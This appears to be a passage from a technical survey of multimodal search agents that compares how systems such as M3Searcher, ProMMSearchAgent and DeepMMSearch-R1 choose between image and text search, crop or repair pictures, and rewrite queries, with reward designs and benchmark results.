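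Wu, Xu and colleagues also found that their agent favored text search before reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues found that untrained Qwen3-VL-8B mostly used text search on all four test sets they examined. On 200 questions that required finding new pictures, it tried text-to-image search on 37.9%, compared with 93.4% after training.

More capable models show a similar preference. In *MERRIN* (2026), 87.7% of the evidence that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved was text and 6.8% was images, although the evidence for the questions was 31.4% text and 35.9% images. Zhang and colleagues compared the tool use of four models on VisBrowse-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 spread its calls fairly evenly over the five tools and scored highest. This is weak evidence that balanced tool use causes better answers, because the comparison covers only four models and a stronger model may be better at both choosing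 tools and answering questions.

A text search can be useless when the query refers to an image the search engine can't see. Early in ProMMSearchAgent's training, for example, the model sent text queries such as "Who is the person in the image?"

### How M3Searcher works

M3Searcher splits the job between two models. A trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B interprets the image, runs the searches and decides when it has enough evidence. Yu and colleagues argue that training a small model to search weakens its general reasoning, so a larger model, which they don't train, reasons over the evidence and writes the answer. While the smaller model was being trained, the larger one was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which accepts only text.

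The MMSearchVQA dataset has 6,000 questions. Yu and colleagues built each one by starting from something in a picture and following links between facts in Wikidata, the database associated with Wikipedia. Each question takes two or three steps and has only one valid answer, and each step comes with a supporting Wikipedia passage.

They trained the model with GRPO and a reward that has several parts:

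- A run that breaks the format rules gets −1.
- A right answer earns a reward, as judged by another model.
- Recognition earns 0.5 if the model correctly identifies the key thing in the picture, 0.25 if it admits uncertainty and describes what it sees, and 0 if it identifies the thing wrongly.
- Text evidence earns up to 0.5, in proportion to the number of reasoning steps that the retrieved passages support.

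The recognition scores discourage guessing. Naming the theatre correctly earns 0.5, naming it incorrectly earns 0, and admitting uncertainty earns 0.25, so guessing has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. An unsure model can score higher by running an image search first, because a correct name earns the full 0.5 whether it comes from memory or from search results. Admitting uncertainty earns credit only for recognition, and refusing to answer the question still counts as wrong.

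The score for text evidence is meant to stop the model from reaching the right answer through the wrong evidence. This happens in the paper's own theatre example, where a search for where Henrik Bull died returned a passage about a different man, Olaf Bull, who died in Oslo at 49. Henrik Bull lived from 1864 to 1953, so the passage can't be about him, but "Oslo" still matched the reference answer.

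With Qwen3-30B-A3B writing the answers, training raised accuracy from 31.5% to 54.8% on MMSearchVQA and from 36.7% to 55.6% on MMSearch. The gain on InfoSeek was smaller, from 31.2% to 39.6%. When DeepSeek-R1, a stronger text-only model, wrote the answers, accuracy reached 59.3% on MMSearchVQA, 63.3% on MMSearch and 42.5% on InfoSeek.

The graded recognition reward accounts for little of this improvement. Without the recognition and text-evidence scores, the trained model still reached 52.3% on MMSearchVQA and 37.3% on InfoSeek, about 2.4 points lower on each. Yu and colleagues removed both scores together, so the recognition score alone may have had a smaller effect.

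### What each tool contributes

Yu and colleagues also took each search tool away in turn, and Wu, Xu and colleagues did the same with ProMSA:

| Tools | M3Searcher, MMSearchVQA | M3Searcher, InfoSeek | ProMSA, InfoSeek | ProMSA, Encyclopedic VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 54.8% | 39.6% | 53.4% | 52.6% |
| Image search only | 43.0% | 32.3% | 21.4% | 34.7% |
| Text search only | 33.8% | 18.7% | 36.8% | 27.6% |

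In every column, the two agents did much better with both tools than with either one alone. When limited to one tool on InfoSeek, M3Searcher did better with image search, while ProMSA did better with text search.

Differences between the tools probably explain this. M3Searcher searches the web with the picture and gets up to 30 page titles, which may contain facts as well as names. Its answering model has no access to the picture, so without an image search it depends on whatever name the small model can supply. ProMSA's image search compares the picture with those from Wikipedia and returns three pages. Its text search for InfoSeek covers only 100,000 pages, so a rough description may be enough to find the right one. These results don't show whether image search or text search is better in general.

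Yu and colleagues tested how much an image search should return, varying the number of similar pictures from 1 to 10 and the number of page titles from 0 to 30. Accuracy fell with more pictures and rose with more titles, so they settled on one picture and 30 titles. They suggest that several near-identical pictures add noise, while the titles help the model identify what the image shows.

### The cost of a fixed order

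A fixed pipeline avoids the choice by always running an image search and then a text search. Yu and colleagues compared this with answering without search. The table gives each model's accuracy without search and then with the fixed pipeline. MRAG-Bench is a test set designed around questions that retrieved pictures can help answer.

| Model | MMSearchVQA | InfoSeek | MMSearch | MRAG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
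| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.4% → 29.8% | 40.2% → 31.8% | 28.2% → 30.8% | 9.2% → 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.1% → 40.4% | 35.2% → 33.3% | 15.3% → 46.2% | 14.1% → 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.1% → 30.0% | 23.5% → 31.8% | 11.7% → 38.1% | 8.6% → 15.7% |

Forcing the models to search hurt most where they already did fairly well. The questions in MMSearchVQA and InfoSeek are about things covered by Wikipedia, and a large model has probably learned many of the answers. On InfoSeek, the two larger models lost accuracy while the smallest one gained 8 points. All three models gained on MRAG-Bench and on MMSearch, which covers news and rare facts.

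The order of the searches isn't the only cause of the losses. In Wu and colleagues' MMSearch-R1 experiments, the same sequence raised every model's accuracy on every test set. Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 28.0% to 59.4% on InfoSeek, but it lost 2 points there in Yu and colleagues' tests. Yu and colleagues copied the prompts and the order but didn't fetch full web pages, so their models had less information. A fixed order is most harmful when the results are poor, because the pipeline can't try another search.

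The figures for Qwen3-VL-235B are also uncertain. With the pipeline, the model scored lower on MMSearch than the 7-billion-parameter model, which is hard to explain by a difference in knowledge. The results may be mislabeled, because the paper's description of the experiment lists a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL instead of the 235-billion one.

M3Searcher beat all three pipelines on MMSearchVQA. It answered only 1.8% of the questions without searching, so its advantage probably comes from choosing what to search for at each step and continuing until it has the evidence. But on MRAG-Bench it scored 24.9%, below the best pipeline's 33.7%.

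### Why MMSearch-R1 did so badly in a later test

Yu and colleagues also tested MMSearch-R1, both in its released form and in a version they retrained with their own tools. Yan and colleagues tested the released form too:

| Test of MMSearch-R1 | InfoSeek | MMSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 55.1% | 53.8% |
| Released model, run by Yan and colleagues | 49.0% | 43.9% |
| Released model, run by Yu and colleagues | 37.1% | 12.3% |
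| Retrained by Yu and colleagues | 20.2% | 7.0% |

The drop on MMSearch probably didn't come from using a different selection of questions. All four scores are consistent with testing on the 171 MMSearch questions that come with a picture. Out of 171, the original score corresponds to 92 right answers, and the two from Yu and colleagues correspond to 21 and 12.

The retrained version almost stopped searching during training. The penalty for searching could have caused this if the new tools rarely led to a right answer.

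The released model's 12.3% is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues had trained it to read summaries of full pages, which Yu and colleagues' tools didn't provide. But Yan and colleagues gave it only titles, links and short excerpts, and it still scored 43.9%. The missing summaries might explain a drop of about 10 points, which leaves another 30 unexplained. The model may have had trouble with the format of the new tools, though it did well enough on InfoSeek to suggest it could use them at least some of the time.

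M3Searcher's 55.6% on this test set is 43 points above the rerun of MMSearch-R1 but only 2 points above MMSearch-R1's original result, so its lead is much less impressive than it looks.

### What ProMMSearchAgent rewards

Yan and colleagues object that MMSearch-R1's reward penalises a search even when the question requires one. Their ProMMSearchAgent, published in April 2026, instead rewards the model for deciding correctly whether to search.

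Qwen2.5-VL-7B first tries each training question eight times without tools. A question is labeled "tool-free" if any attempt is right and "tool-required" if all eight fail. Of the 6,549 training questions, which are based on news stories, 34.5% were labeled tool-free. Because the tools are off, a habit of searching can't distort the labels, but one lucky guess is enough to make a question tool-free. In a check of 200 tool-required questions, 78.5% did need outside facts.

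The reward gives 0.7 for a right answer, 0.2 for a decision that matches the label and 0.1 for correct format. Assuming the format is correct, the totals are:

| Outcome | Tool-required question | Tool-free question |
|---|---|---|
| Right, without a tool | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Right, with a tool | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, without a tool | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Wrong, with a tool | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On a tool-free question, searching increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 29 percentage points (0.2 / 0.7). This threshold limits the harm from lucky guesses. If the model has a 10% chance unaided and a 60% chance with a search, it should still search. If the chances are 25% and 50%, guessing has the higher expected reward.

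The 0.2 reward doesn't depend on which tool the model uses, although the paper describes it as teaching the model to search when it is unsure of the picture or the facts. On a question that requires a tool, a model that types "Who is the person in the image?" into text search earns the same 0.2 as one that searches with the picture. The model can therefore learn to choose between the tools only from whether its final answers are right.

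To test the reward, Yan and colleagues trained several versions on the same data. These are averages over the five test sets used for MMSearch-R1, and tool use is the share of questions on which the model called at least one tool:

| Version | Accuracy | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.0% | 81.7% |
| Full reward | 52.8% | 88.8% |
| No reward for the decision | 52.6% | 99.8% |
| Reward for any tool call | 48.8% | 99.6% |
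| Penalty as in MMSearch-R1 | 47.7% | 81.9% |
| Decision reward raised from 0.2 to 0.3 | 49.5% | 89.1% |

The model already called a tool on most questions before training, so training mainly improved how it used tools. Yan and colleagues report that the untrained model often picked the wrong kind of search, wrote poor queries or failed to use what it found.

Rewarding the decision led to somewhat fewer searches but hardly changed accuracy. On MMSearch, the version without this reward was 3.3 points more accurate. Slightly raising the reward's weight lowered accuracy by 3 points on average, although Yan and colleagues call the method robust to the choice of weights. Differences of this size may be chance variation between training runs, so the 5-point advantage over the MMSearch-R1 penalty is also less certain.

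### Training on stored search results

Live searches are slow and expensive, and their results change from day to day, so Yan and colleagues trained their agent on stored material. Text searches used a copy of Wikipedia from October 2025, split into short passages, and returned the three closest passages. For image search, they ran Google Lens once on every training and test picture and saved the results. Each image search then returned three saved pictures with their page titles.

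Wikipedia won't contain the answer to every question about the news. If the model were rewarded only for right answers, it might learn from failed searches to stop searching. The extra 0.2 reward encourages it to keep searching when its own knowledge isn't enough, even if the stored copy of Wikipedia lacks the answer.

For testing, the researchers replaced the Wikipedia copy with live Google text search. To compare the two sources, they took 246 questions on which the agent had used text search and kept its queries unchanged. The agent answered 64.1% correctly with Google's results and 56.1% with the Wikipedia copy. The queries it had learned to write therefore worked with a search engine it had never used in training.

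After one pass through the training data, the agent trained with live Google search scored only 1.9 points higher than the one trained on stored text, which averaged 48.8%. Tool calls took 6,018 seconds with live search and 457 seconds with stored text, and live search also cost $0.50 per thousand calls.

The finished agent, ProMMSearchAgent, beat Yan and colleagues' run of MMSearch-R1 on all five test sets, including by 11.3 points on MMSearch and 6.3 on InfoSeek. Its lead over the scores in the original MMSearch-R1 paper is smaller, at 1.4 points on MMSearch and 0.2 on InfoSeek. That second comparison favours MMSearch-R1, which received full pages, while ProMMSearchAgent received only excerpts.

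Only text search was live in these tests. Image search used the saved Google Lens results, so the experiments don't show how the agent would handle live image results. The agent could search with the picture only once per question and had to use the whole picture.

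## Forming the image query: whole picture, crop or repaired picture

An agent that can search only with the whole picture, like ProMMSearchAgent, relies on the search engine to pick out what the user is asking about. The engine usually receives the picture without the question, so it may return pages about something else in the picture. Agents can reduce this problem by cropping the picture to the relevant region before searching, or by repairing a picture that is sideways, badly lit or partly covered.

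### What an image search engine compares

Many search systems built for research turn each picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents what it shows. They compute an embedding for the query and return the stored pictures whose embeddings are most similar, usually by this measure:

similarity = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

Here q is the embedding of the query and c is the embedding of a stored picture. The top of the fraction multiplies each number in q by the corresponding number in c and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the pictures have nothing in common.

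Hu and Tu (2026), in *Region-R1*, point out that one embedding has to represent the whole picture, including the background and any objects the question isn't about. Suppose a user at an air show photographs a Spitfire parked behind a field of tents and visitors, and asks who designed it. To keep the arithmetic short, let each embedding have only two numbers, one for how strongly the picture shows a Spitfire and one for how strongly it shows an air show. (The numbers in real embeddings have no such tidy meanings.)

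| Query | Embedding | Similarity to a close-up of a Spitfire (3, 1) | Similarity to a crowd at an air show (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | (1, 3) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Crop around the plane | (5, 1) | 0.99 | 0.20 |

The whole photograph retrieves pages about air shows, and the crop retrieves pages about Spitfires.

This problem is common in photographs from smart glasses, whose wide-angle cameras make things look small and often leave them off-centre. *PixSearch* (Kim, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wearer who asks whether a car can seat seven people, which depends on the exact model. The system can search with a region of the picture, the whole picture or text. On CRAG-MM, a test set that includes such photographs, its relative accuracy gain over whole-picture retrieval was 18.3%, and 22.3% on the wearable-camera photographs. Cropping may account for only part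 of this, since the system can also send text queries and search several times.

### Ten defects and their repairs

In *Fix Before Search*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much various image defects harm a search. They damaged each of 4,670 pictures in ten ways to make 46,700 queries. In the main experiment, the search engine compared InfoSeek pictures directly with short Wikipedia passages, and they measured recall, which is how often the right passage was among the top five results.

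| Defect | How the researchers made it | Ideal repair | Fall in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture on a screen | Placed it in one of four cluttered scenes | Find the screen and crop to it | 98.6% |
| Grid of four | Put it beside three unrelated pictures | Crop to the right quarter | 80.6% |
| Rotation | Turned it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | Turn it back | 49% |
| Mirror image | Flipped it | Flip it back | 33.5% |
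| Covered area | Pasted another object over part of it | Mask the object in white | 23.1% |
| Missing edges | Kept 40–70% of its width and height | None | 19.1% |
| Noise | Added random specks | Filter out the specks | 12.3% |
| Blur | Blurred it | Sharpen it | 5.2% |
| Brightness | Made it too dark or too bright | Correct the brightness | 4.7% |
| Watermark | Added faint text in a corner | Mask the text in white | Very small |

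Competing objects did the most harm, as in the air show example. Rotation did far more harm than blur, although rotating a picture by 90 degrees removes no information. Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns when the search engine compared pictures with pictures.

In a test of how much a repair could achieve, applying the right tool with exactly the right settings recovered most of the lost accuracy for rotated pictures, mirror images and pictures on a screen. Correcting the brightness, blur or noise made little difference, partly because these defects had done less harm and partly because sharpening and filtering themselves lose some detail.

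The watermark, which read "Sanfrancisco, California", hardly affected what the search returned, but it could mislead the model that wrote the answer. When the model was given a watermarked photograph of Lake Sils in Switzerland, it answered that the lake was in the United States. It gave the right country after a white mask covered the text.

### Whether models choose the right repair

Models not trained for this task were poor at it. Zhang and colleagues gave several of them, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-30B, a set of repair tools and let them decide which to use. The improvements were small and came mainly on rotated and mirrored pictures. Most models used the same few tools on everything and often chose the wrong settings, which include the direction to turn a sideways picture.

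The researchers also ran a small test with Google Lens, using 25 InfoSeek questions. With undamaged pictures, 56% of the answers were right. The table gives the accuracy for some of the defects and an average over all ten, recalculated from the individual results because the printed averages don't match them:

| Defect | No repair | Untrained model's repair | Trained model's repair | Ideal repair |
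|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture on a screen | 12% | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| Grid of four | 16% | 24% | 36% | 64% |
| Rotation | 44% | 32% | 48% | 52% |
| Covered area | 44% | 36% | 40% | 48% |
| Brightness | 48% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Watermark | 12% | 8% | 60% | 56% |
| Average of all ten | 35.2% | 28.8% | 45.6% | 48.8% |

One question is worth 4 points here, so most differences within a row could be due to chance. On average, though, the system was less accurate with the untrained model's repairs than with no repair.

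The trained model, Qwen3-VL-4B, learned from 1,000 damaged pictures made from 100 originals. In the main experiment, it chose tools about as well as GPT-4o or better, but GPT-4o was better at judging how far to turn a picture and which way to flip it.

This training may work less well on users' own photographs. The model was trained and tested on the same ten artificial defects, applied one at a time, whereas a real photograph can be dark, tilted and cluttered at once. The watermark always had the same words in the same corner, and only four scenes had screens. For the grids and screens, the question also included a location to look in, such as the "upper left part" of the image.

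### Describing the region in words

Builders of search agents have concentrated on cropping. Narayan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepMMSearch-R1*, a project from Apple, objected that MMSearch-R1 could search only with the whole picture and only once. Their agent can search with part of the picture, which for the air show photograph would work like this:

1. The agent writes a short description of what it wants to search for, such as "the fighter plane behind the tents".
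2. Grounding DINO, a separate model that finds the region matching a phrase, draws a box around the plane, and the software cuts it out.
3. The image search engine returns similar pictures with information from their pages, and GPT-5 condenses the top five results into a short description.

The agent doesn't have to supply coordinates, but its description must single out one thing. "The plane" would be a poor description if there were six planes on the field.

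The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. For the first, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro work through 200,000 InfoSeek questions with the search tools, and kept the roughly 47,000 runs that ended in the right answer. They picked 10,000 of these, spread evenly across subjects, half of them runs that needed a search. Qwen learned to reproduce the reasoning and tool calls in these runs.

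The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on the training questions from MMSearch-R1, which need image search more often. A correct answer earned 90% of the reward, and correct formatting earned the other 10%. Searches carried no penalty, but the number of tool calls was limited.

With the same tools, the untrained model averaged 48.2% accuracy over six test sets. Its average rose to 56.2% after the first training stage and 57.1% after the second. MMSearch-R1 averaged 50.6% with the same search engines.

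Cropping added an average of 1.75 points across the six test sets. Questions in two of them, OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, rarely need a search, which lowers the average. Narayan and colleagues saw larger gains on SimpleVQA and Dyn-VQA.

Reinforcement learning then reduced cropped searches by 36.8% on Dyn-VQA and 34.9% on OK-VQA, while accuracy rose slightly on both. The researchers conclude that the model learned to crop only when necessary, and they give an example of a needless crop that disappeared after training. But crops may also have seldom changed the answer, in which case the reward would have done little to encourage them. The 1.75-point gain comes from the first stage, so it doesn't show how much cropping contributes to the finished agent.

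### Trying several regions at several sizes

One crop may not be enough. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-DeepResearch*, found that crops of the same object at different sizes can return very different results. A tight crop of the Spitfire might cut off the wings, while a loose one might include the tents again. Their agent therefore learns from runs that try many crops. To create the image-search part of these runs, the researchers used a loop:

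1. A multimodal model reads the question and draws several boxes on the picture, at different sizes and around different things.
2. The software runs an image search on each crop and opens the pages it finds.
3. Another model summarises each page and checks whether the pictures on it match the crop.
4. A judge model decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, the first model draws new boxes.

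They write the judge's decision after round t as

hₜ = Judge(picture, question, evidence so far, true answer)

where 1 ends the loop and 0 continues it.

The judge has the true answer, so it can recognise useful evidence that a searcher without the answer might overlook. Such a judge is available only while the training data is being built, so when a user asks a question, the agent has to decide for itself when to stop. The training data also includes only runs that ended in the right answer, so it has examples of failed crops followed by success, but none in which the right response was to give up.

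After the loop, a text-only research model received a written description of the picture and the evidence so far, and continued with text searches, page visits and code. The researchers joined both parts into one run. They trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on 30,000 runs, 8,000 of them text-only. They then trained the larger model, which has 30 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning on 15,000 questions, allowing up to 50 turns for each.

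The table compares these models with the same base models using the same kind of search tools without the extra training:

| Test set | 8B, base | 8B, trained | 30B, base | 30B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSearch | 52.0% | 69.6% | 55.0% | 69.6% |
| MMSearch-Plus | 11.3% | 20.4% | 10.0% | 28.5% |
| LiveVQA | 63.0% | 76.7% | 60.0% | 77.6% |
| FVQA | 58.7% | 64.7% | 57.7% | 74.2% |
| BrowseComp-VL | 38.6% | 42.6% | 42.6% | 53.7% |
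| Average, including VDR-Bench | 40.1% | 50.5% | 40.9% | 56.9% |

The average gains of 10.4 and 16.0 points reflect everything the models learned, including how to carry out long text searches. To measure the effect of cropping, Huang and colleagues compared different kinds of search with the 30B model:

| Searches allowed | MMSearch-Plus | BrowseComp-VL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Whole picture | 10.0% | 26.1% |
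| Crops | 22.7% | 30.8% |
| Whole picture and text | 23.5% | 48.4% |
| Crops and text | 28.5% | 53.7% |

On MMSearch-Plus, crops beat the whole picture by 12.7 points without text search but by only 5.0 with text search. Text search can apparently make up for much of what a poor image search misses there. On BrowseComp-VL, crops led by about 5 points with or without text search. On VDR-Bench, which largely the same team designed to make whole-picture search insufficient, crops led by only 3.6 points without text search but by 21.8 with it.

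All of these gaps may overstate the benefit of cropping. The finished model had learned from runs with many crops, so when limited to the whole picture it could do worse than a model trained to search with only the whole picture.

### Choosing between the whole picture and a region

Cropping can also remove what the agent needs. If the user asks which air show a photo was taken at, the tents and banners are better evidence than the plane. In *Glance-or-Gaze*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between a "glance" at the whole picture and a "gaze" at one region. The models first imitated 5,750 example runs, after people had checked that any crops in them were relevant to the question. They were then trained with reinforcement learning on questions they usually got wrong.

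To test the choice, Bai and colleagues trained versions that couldn't crop the picture or reconsider where to look:

| Model after imitation | Without cropping | With cropping | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.8% | 43.3% | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.3% | 50.2% | +1.8 |

These averages over six test sets are close to the 1.75 points that Narayan and colleagues found. The largest single gain was 7.6 points, or 13 of 171 questions, for Qwen3-VL on MMSearch. Qwen2.5-VL got one fewer question right on the same test set when it could crop, so the effect there is unreliable.

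Cropping probably adds little on these test sets because the subject of the question often fills much of the picture already. Reinforcement learning raised the averages much more, by 9.9 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 6.7 for Qwen3-VL.

It also made the models search more. The share of questions on which Qwen3-VL combined several kinds of search rose from 28.7% to 76.7%, and both models ended up answering fewer than 3% of questions without searching. Neither this reward nor DeepMMSearch-R1's penalises searching, so the rewards don't explain why DeepMMSearch-R1 made many fewer cropped searches while these models searched more. The harder training questions in *Glance-or-Gaze* may partly explain the difference.

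### Cropping in order to read

A crop can be useful even if the agent never sends it to a search engine. The agent in *SenseNova-MARS* (Chng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company SenseTime, has a separate cropping tool that it uses to look at details more closely.

One of the paper's examples is a question about a picture of a stadium. It asks how many years passed between the founding of the company on a red sign above Gate 4 and the start of the stadium's construction. The agent cropped the picture to a box one twentieth of its width and height, read the name "Rakuten", and found through a text search that the company was founded in 1997. It then ran an image search, which identified the Japan National Stadium. The agent gave 2016 as the start of construction and answered 19 years. Neither the whole picture nor a crop of the sign would have worked well for finding both the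 company and the stadium.

The agent may not be able to use its crops as search queries. The paper describes an image search tool that accepts any picture in the conversation, but according to the agent's instructions, the tool takes no input. Training used stored search results for the original pictures, so the agent had little chance to practise searching with its own crops.

Chng and colleagues also built a test set, HR-MMSearch, from 305 high-resolution news photographs taken in 2025. Each question is about an object or piece of text that covers less than 5% of the picture. Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 27.9% to 41.6% and the 32-billion-parameter version's from 34.4% to 54.4%. Both models had the same three tools before and after training. MMSearch-R1, which has no cropping tool, scored 20.3%.

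Their ablation varies the questions used for reinforcement learning and leaves the cropping tool in place, so it doesn't measure what the tool itself adds. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version:

| Questions used for reinforcement learning | MMSearch | HR-MMSearch |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.8% | 29.8% |
| Close inspection of pictures | 54.1% | 33.1% |
| Search | 55.0% | 36.8% |
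| Both | 59.1% | 38.5% |

Even on HR-MMSearch, training on search helped more than training on image inspection, and training on both worked best. Chng and colleagues write that training on inspection alone caused a major drop on search tasks, but their reported scores show small gains.

The trained agents cropped where it was useful. The 8B version rarely cropped on MMSearch and did so much more often on HR-MMSearch. Reinforcement learning also reduced the 7B version's tool calls from about four per question to about two.

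### Wrong crops, lost context and extra calls

Agents often crop the wrong thing. In an automatic check by Bai and colleagues, about half of the crops contained information relevant to the answer, even after reinforcement learning (48.9% for Qwen3-VL and 51.3% for Qwen2.5-VL). When they examined 100 of Qwen3-VL's runs by hand, they judged 75% of the crops suitable, up from 59% before reinforcement learning.

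A wrong crop does less harm if the agent notices it. Qwen3-VL reconsidered 30% of its wrong crops before reinforcement learning and 70% afterwards. Combined with the hand-checked figures, this means the share of crops that were wrong and not reconsidered fell from about 29% to about 8%. The sample is small, and reconsidering a crop doesn't guarantee that the next one is better.

Hu and Tu measured what a bad crop does to search results. For each question, they took 20 results from a search with the whole picture and reordered them by their similarity to different versions of it. The table shows how often the right result came first or in the top ten:

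| Version of the picture | InfoSeek, first | InfoSeek, top ten | Encyclopedic VQA, first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 46.3% | 77.3% | 14.2% |
| Random region | 10.6% | 40.7% | 1.2% |
| Centre | 38.8% | 66.6% | 7.5% |
| Region chosen by untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8% | 75.1% | 16.1% |
| Region or whole picture, chosen by a trained 3B model | 66.5% | 80.2% | 44.7% |

Searching with a centre crop worked worse than searching with the whole picture. With the untrained model's crops, the right result came first more often than with the whole picture, but it was also missing from the top ten more often. So if an agent sees only five or ten results, a wrong crop can make it miss a page that it would have found with the whole picture.

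The trained model did better on both counts. It could keep the whole picture, and training rewarded it for doing so when the right result was already first. The experiment only reorders results a search has already found. If the first search used a bad crop, it could miss the right page, which is one reason Hu and Tu give for not cropping at that stage.

A correct crop can also remove useful context. A plain stone tower may be almost impossible to identify unless the rest of the castle is in view. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, cutting off the edges of a picture lowered recall by 19.1%, and no repair could restore the missing edges.

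Cropping also takes time and money because the agent has to find the region and then search for each crop separately. Vision-DeepResearch can take dozens of steps and hundreds of calls to answer a question. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) lets an agent submit several regions in one call, even from different pictures, which saves turns but may not reduce the number of searches. Kim and colleagues built region-finding into the model, and their system answered with 36.4% less delay than a pipeline of separate models.

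Newer agents still keep both options. The one in *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) can search with the original picture, a crop, or both as separate queries. Using both takes one extra call but gives the agent a second chance if the crop is wrong or the background is distracting.

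## Writing and revising text queries

After an agent identifies what a picture shows, it often still has to look up a fact with a text search. The search engine receives only words, so a query about "this aircraft" doesn't identify the aircraft. The agent has to rewrite the question so that someone who had never seen the picture could understand it.

### From "this aircraft" to a usable query

The agent replaces a pointing word such as "this" with a name, or with a description if it isn't sure of the name. It keeps what the user wants to know, along with any condition such as a place or date, and drops the rest. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) gives a simple example. A user shows an image of a Volkswagen Beetle and asks, "When does this car stop production?" The system searches for "When does the Volkswagen Beetle stop production?"

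For the Spitfire photograph, an agent might write any of these:

| Query | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Supermarine Spitfire designer | Pages naming R. J. Mitchell |
| Hawker Hurricane designer | Pages naming Sydney Camm, the right answer for the wrong plane |
| British Second World War fighter with elliptical wings, designer | Pages about the Spitfire, probably mixed with pages about other fighters |

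The Hurricane query does the most harm because its results contain no sign that the photograph shows a different plane. The description may require an extra search, because the agent first has to find the plane's name in the results, but it doesn't commit the agent to a wrong guess. The description has to be distinctive, because "old grey propeller plane" would fit hundreds of aircraft.

Zhang, Sundara Rajan and colleagues (2026) follow the same rule in *Reasoning-Augmented Representations for Multimodal Retrieval*. Their rewriting model names the thing if it recognises it and otherwise describes it briefly, for example as "a black-and-yellow wasp". They also added written descriptions to the stored pictures and trained the search system on the new text. On one InfoSeek task, the right result came first 2.8 points more often. But in their ablations, most of the gain on knowledge questions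 came from the stored descriptions, not the rewritten queries. Their search system can also read pictures, so it relies less on a name in the query than a text engine does.

### Leaving out too much or too little

Jiang and colleagues found five kinds of faulty query when they examined the output of Qwen2-VL-7B:

- It dropped a condition. Asked when Apple's Vision Pro headset came out in China, it left out "China".
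- It searched for the whole question when only part of it needed looking up. To check whether Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* and Antoni Clavé's *Grand Collage* are both oil paintings, it would have been enough to search for the obscure one.
- It ignored a name that the image search had already found.
- It sent the user's question unchanged.
- It searched for something irrelevant, for instance because it had picked the wrong name from the image results.

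Adding more words isn't a reliable remedy. *BRIDGE* (2026) compares several ways of writing queries for 2,803 technical questions that come with pictures such as screenshots and diagrams. GPT-4o first describes the picture in words, and a smaller model condenses the question and description into a search query. The measure, nDCG@10, depends on how high the right documents rank. If there is only one right document, the score is

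1 / log₂(rank + 1)

so first place earns 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. Anything lower earns nothing. These are the averages, multiplied by 100:

| Query | Score |
|---|---|
| Question without the picture | 25.4 |
| Question plus picture description | 27.8 |
| Rewritten by a model trained on example rewrites | 28.5 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o without special training | 29.6 |
| Rewritten by a model trained with reinforcement learning | 29.7 |
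| Expanded with an imagined document (Query2Doc) | 14.5 |
| Replaced by an imagined document (HyDE) | 11.2 |

The imagined documents did worse than the question alone, though the comparison probably exaggerates the gap because the search engine had been trained to handle condensed queries. The rewriting model did no better than GPT-4o, even though it was trained on part of the same question collection and its score may include questions it had seen in training.

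### What to do after a poor result

The simplest revision is to change the wording. If "Supermarine Spitfire designer" returned only pages about model kits, the agent could try "Supermarine Spitfire chief designer 1930s". Removing details can also help, since few pages will match a query that mentions the plane, its paintwork, the tents and the weather.

A question with several steps often needs several queries. To answer "Where was the designer of this aircraft born?", the agent can search for the Spitfire's designer and then for Mitchell's birthplace. Zhang and colleagues tell the agent in VisBrowse-Bench to work this way, summarising what it has learned before choosing the next sub-question. *Question's Gambit* (2026) breaks a text question into clues before the agent begins, runs one search for each clue combined with the full question, and merges and reranks the results.

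An agent can send several queries at once if none depends on another's result. Tao and colleagues show a run in which a user gave the agent a picture of a game and asked which games its publisher released in 2024, excluding those from the publisher's white-label service, which markets games for other studios. The agent cropped the picture to a character and ran an image search, which identified the game as *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. It then sent three text queries together: one for Kepler Interactive's 2024 games, one for its white-label service and one for the publisher of *Clair Obscur*.

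The third query was a useful check, because one summary from the image search had wrongly listed Hello Games as the publisher. Five results for the third query listed Kepler. The agent answered with four games and left out those from the white-label service. Searching this way requires more reading, since the three queries returned 15 page summaries.

### How ProMSA repeats a search without repeating its results

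A text query is easy to reword, but an agent that searches with the same picture twice will normally get the same pages. In ProMSA, Wu, Xu and colleagues avoid this with an exclusion list. At each step t, the agent chooses one action:

uₜ ∈ {image search, text search, stop}

It writes its reasoning, the action and the details the action needs. A text search takes a query that the model writes, and an image search takes the original picture. Both also take the list of pages the agent has already retrieved:

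- exclude = Pₜ
- Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ ∪ {newly retrieved pages}

Suppose the first image search on the Spitfire photograph returns pages about the Hurricane, the Typhoon and the Mustang. The second search skips those pages and returns the next three closest matches, which may include the Spitfire. Another model briefly summarizes what is relevant to the question on each page.

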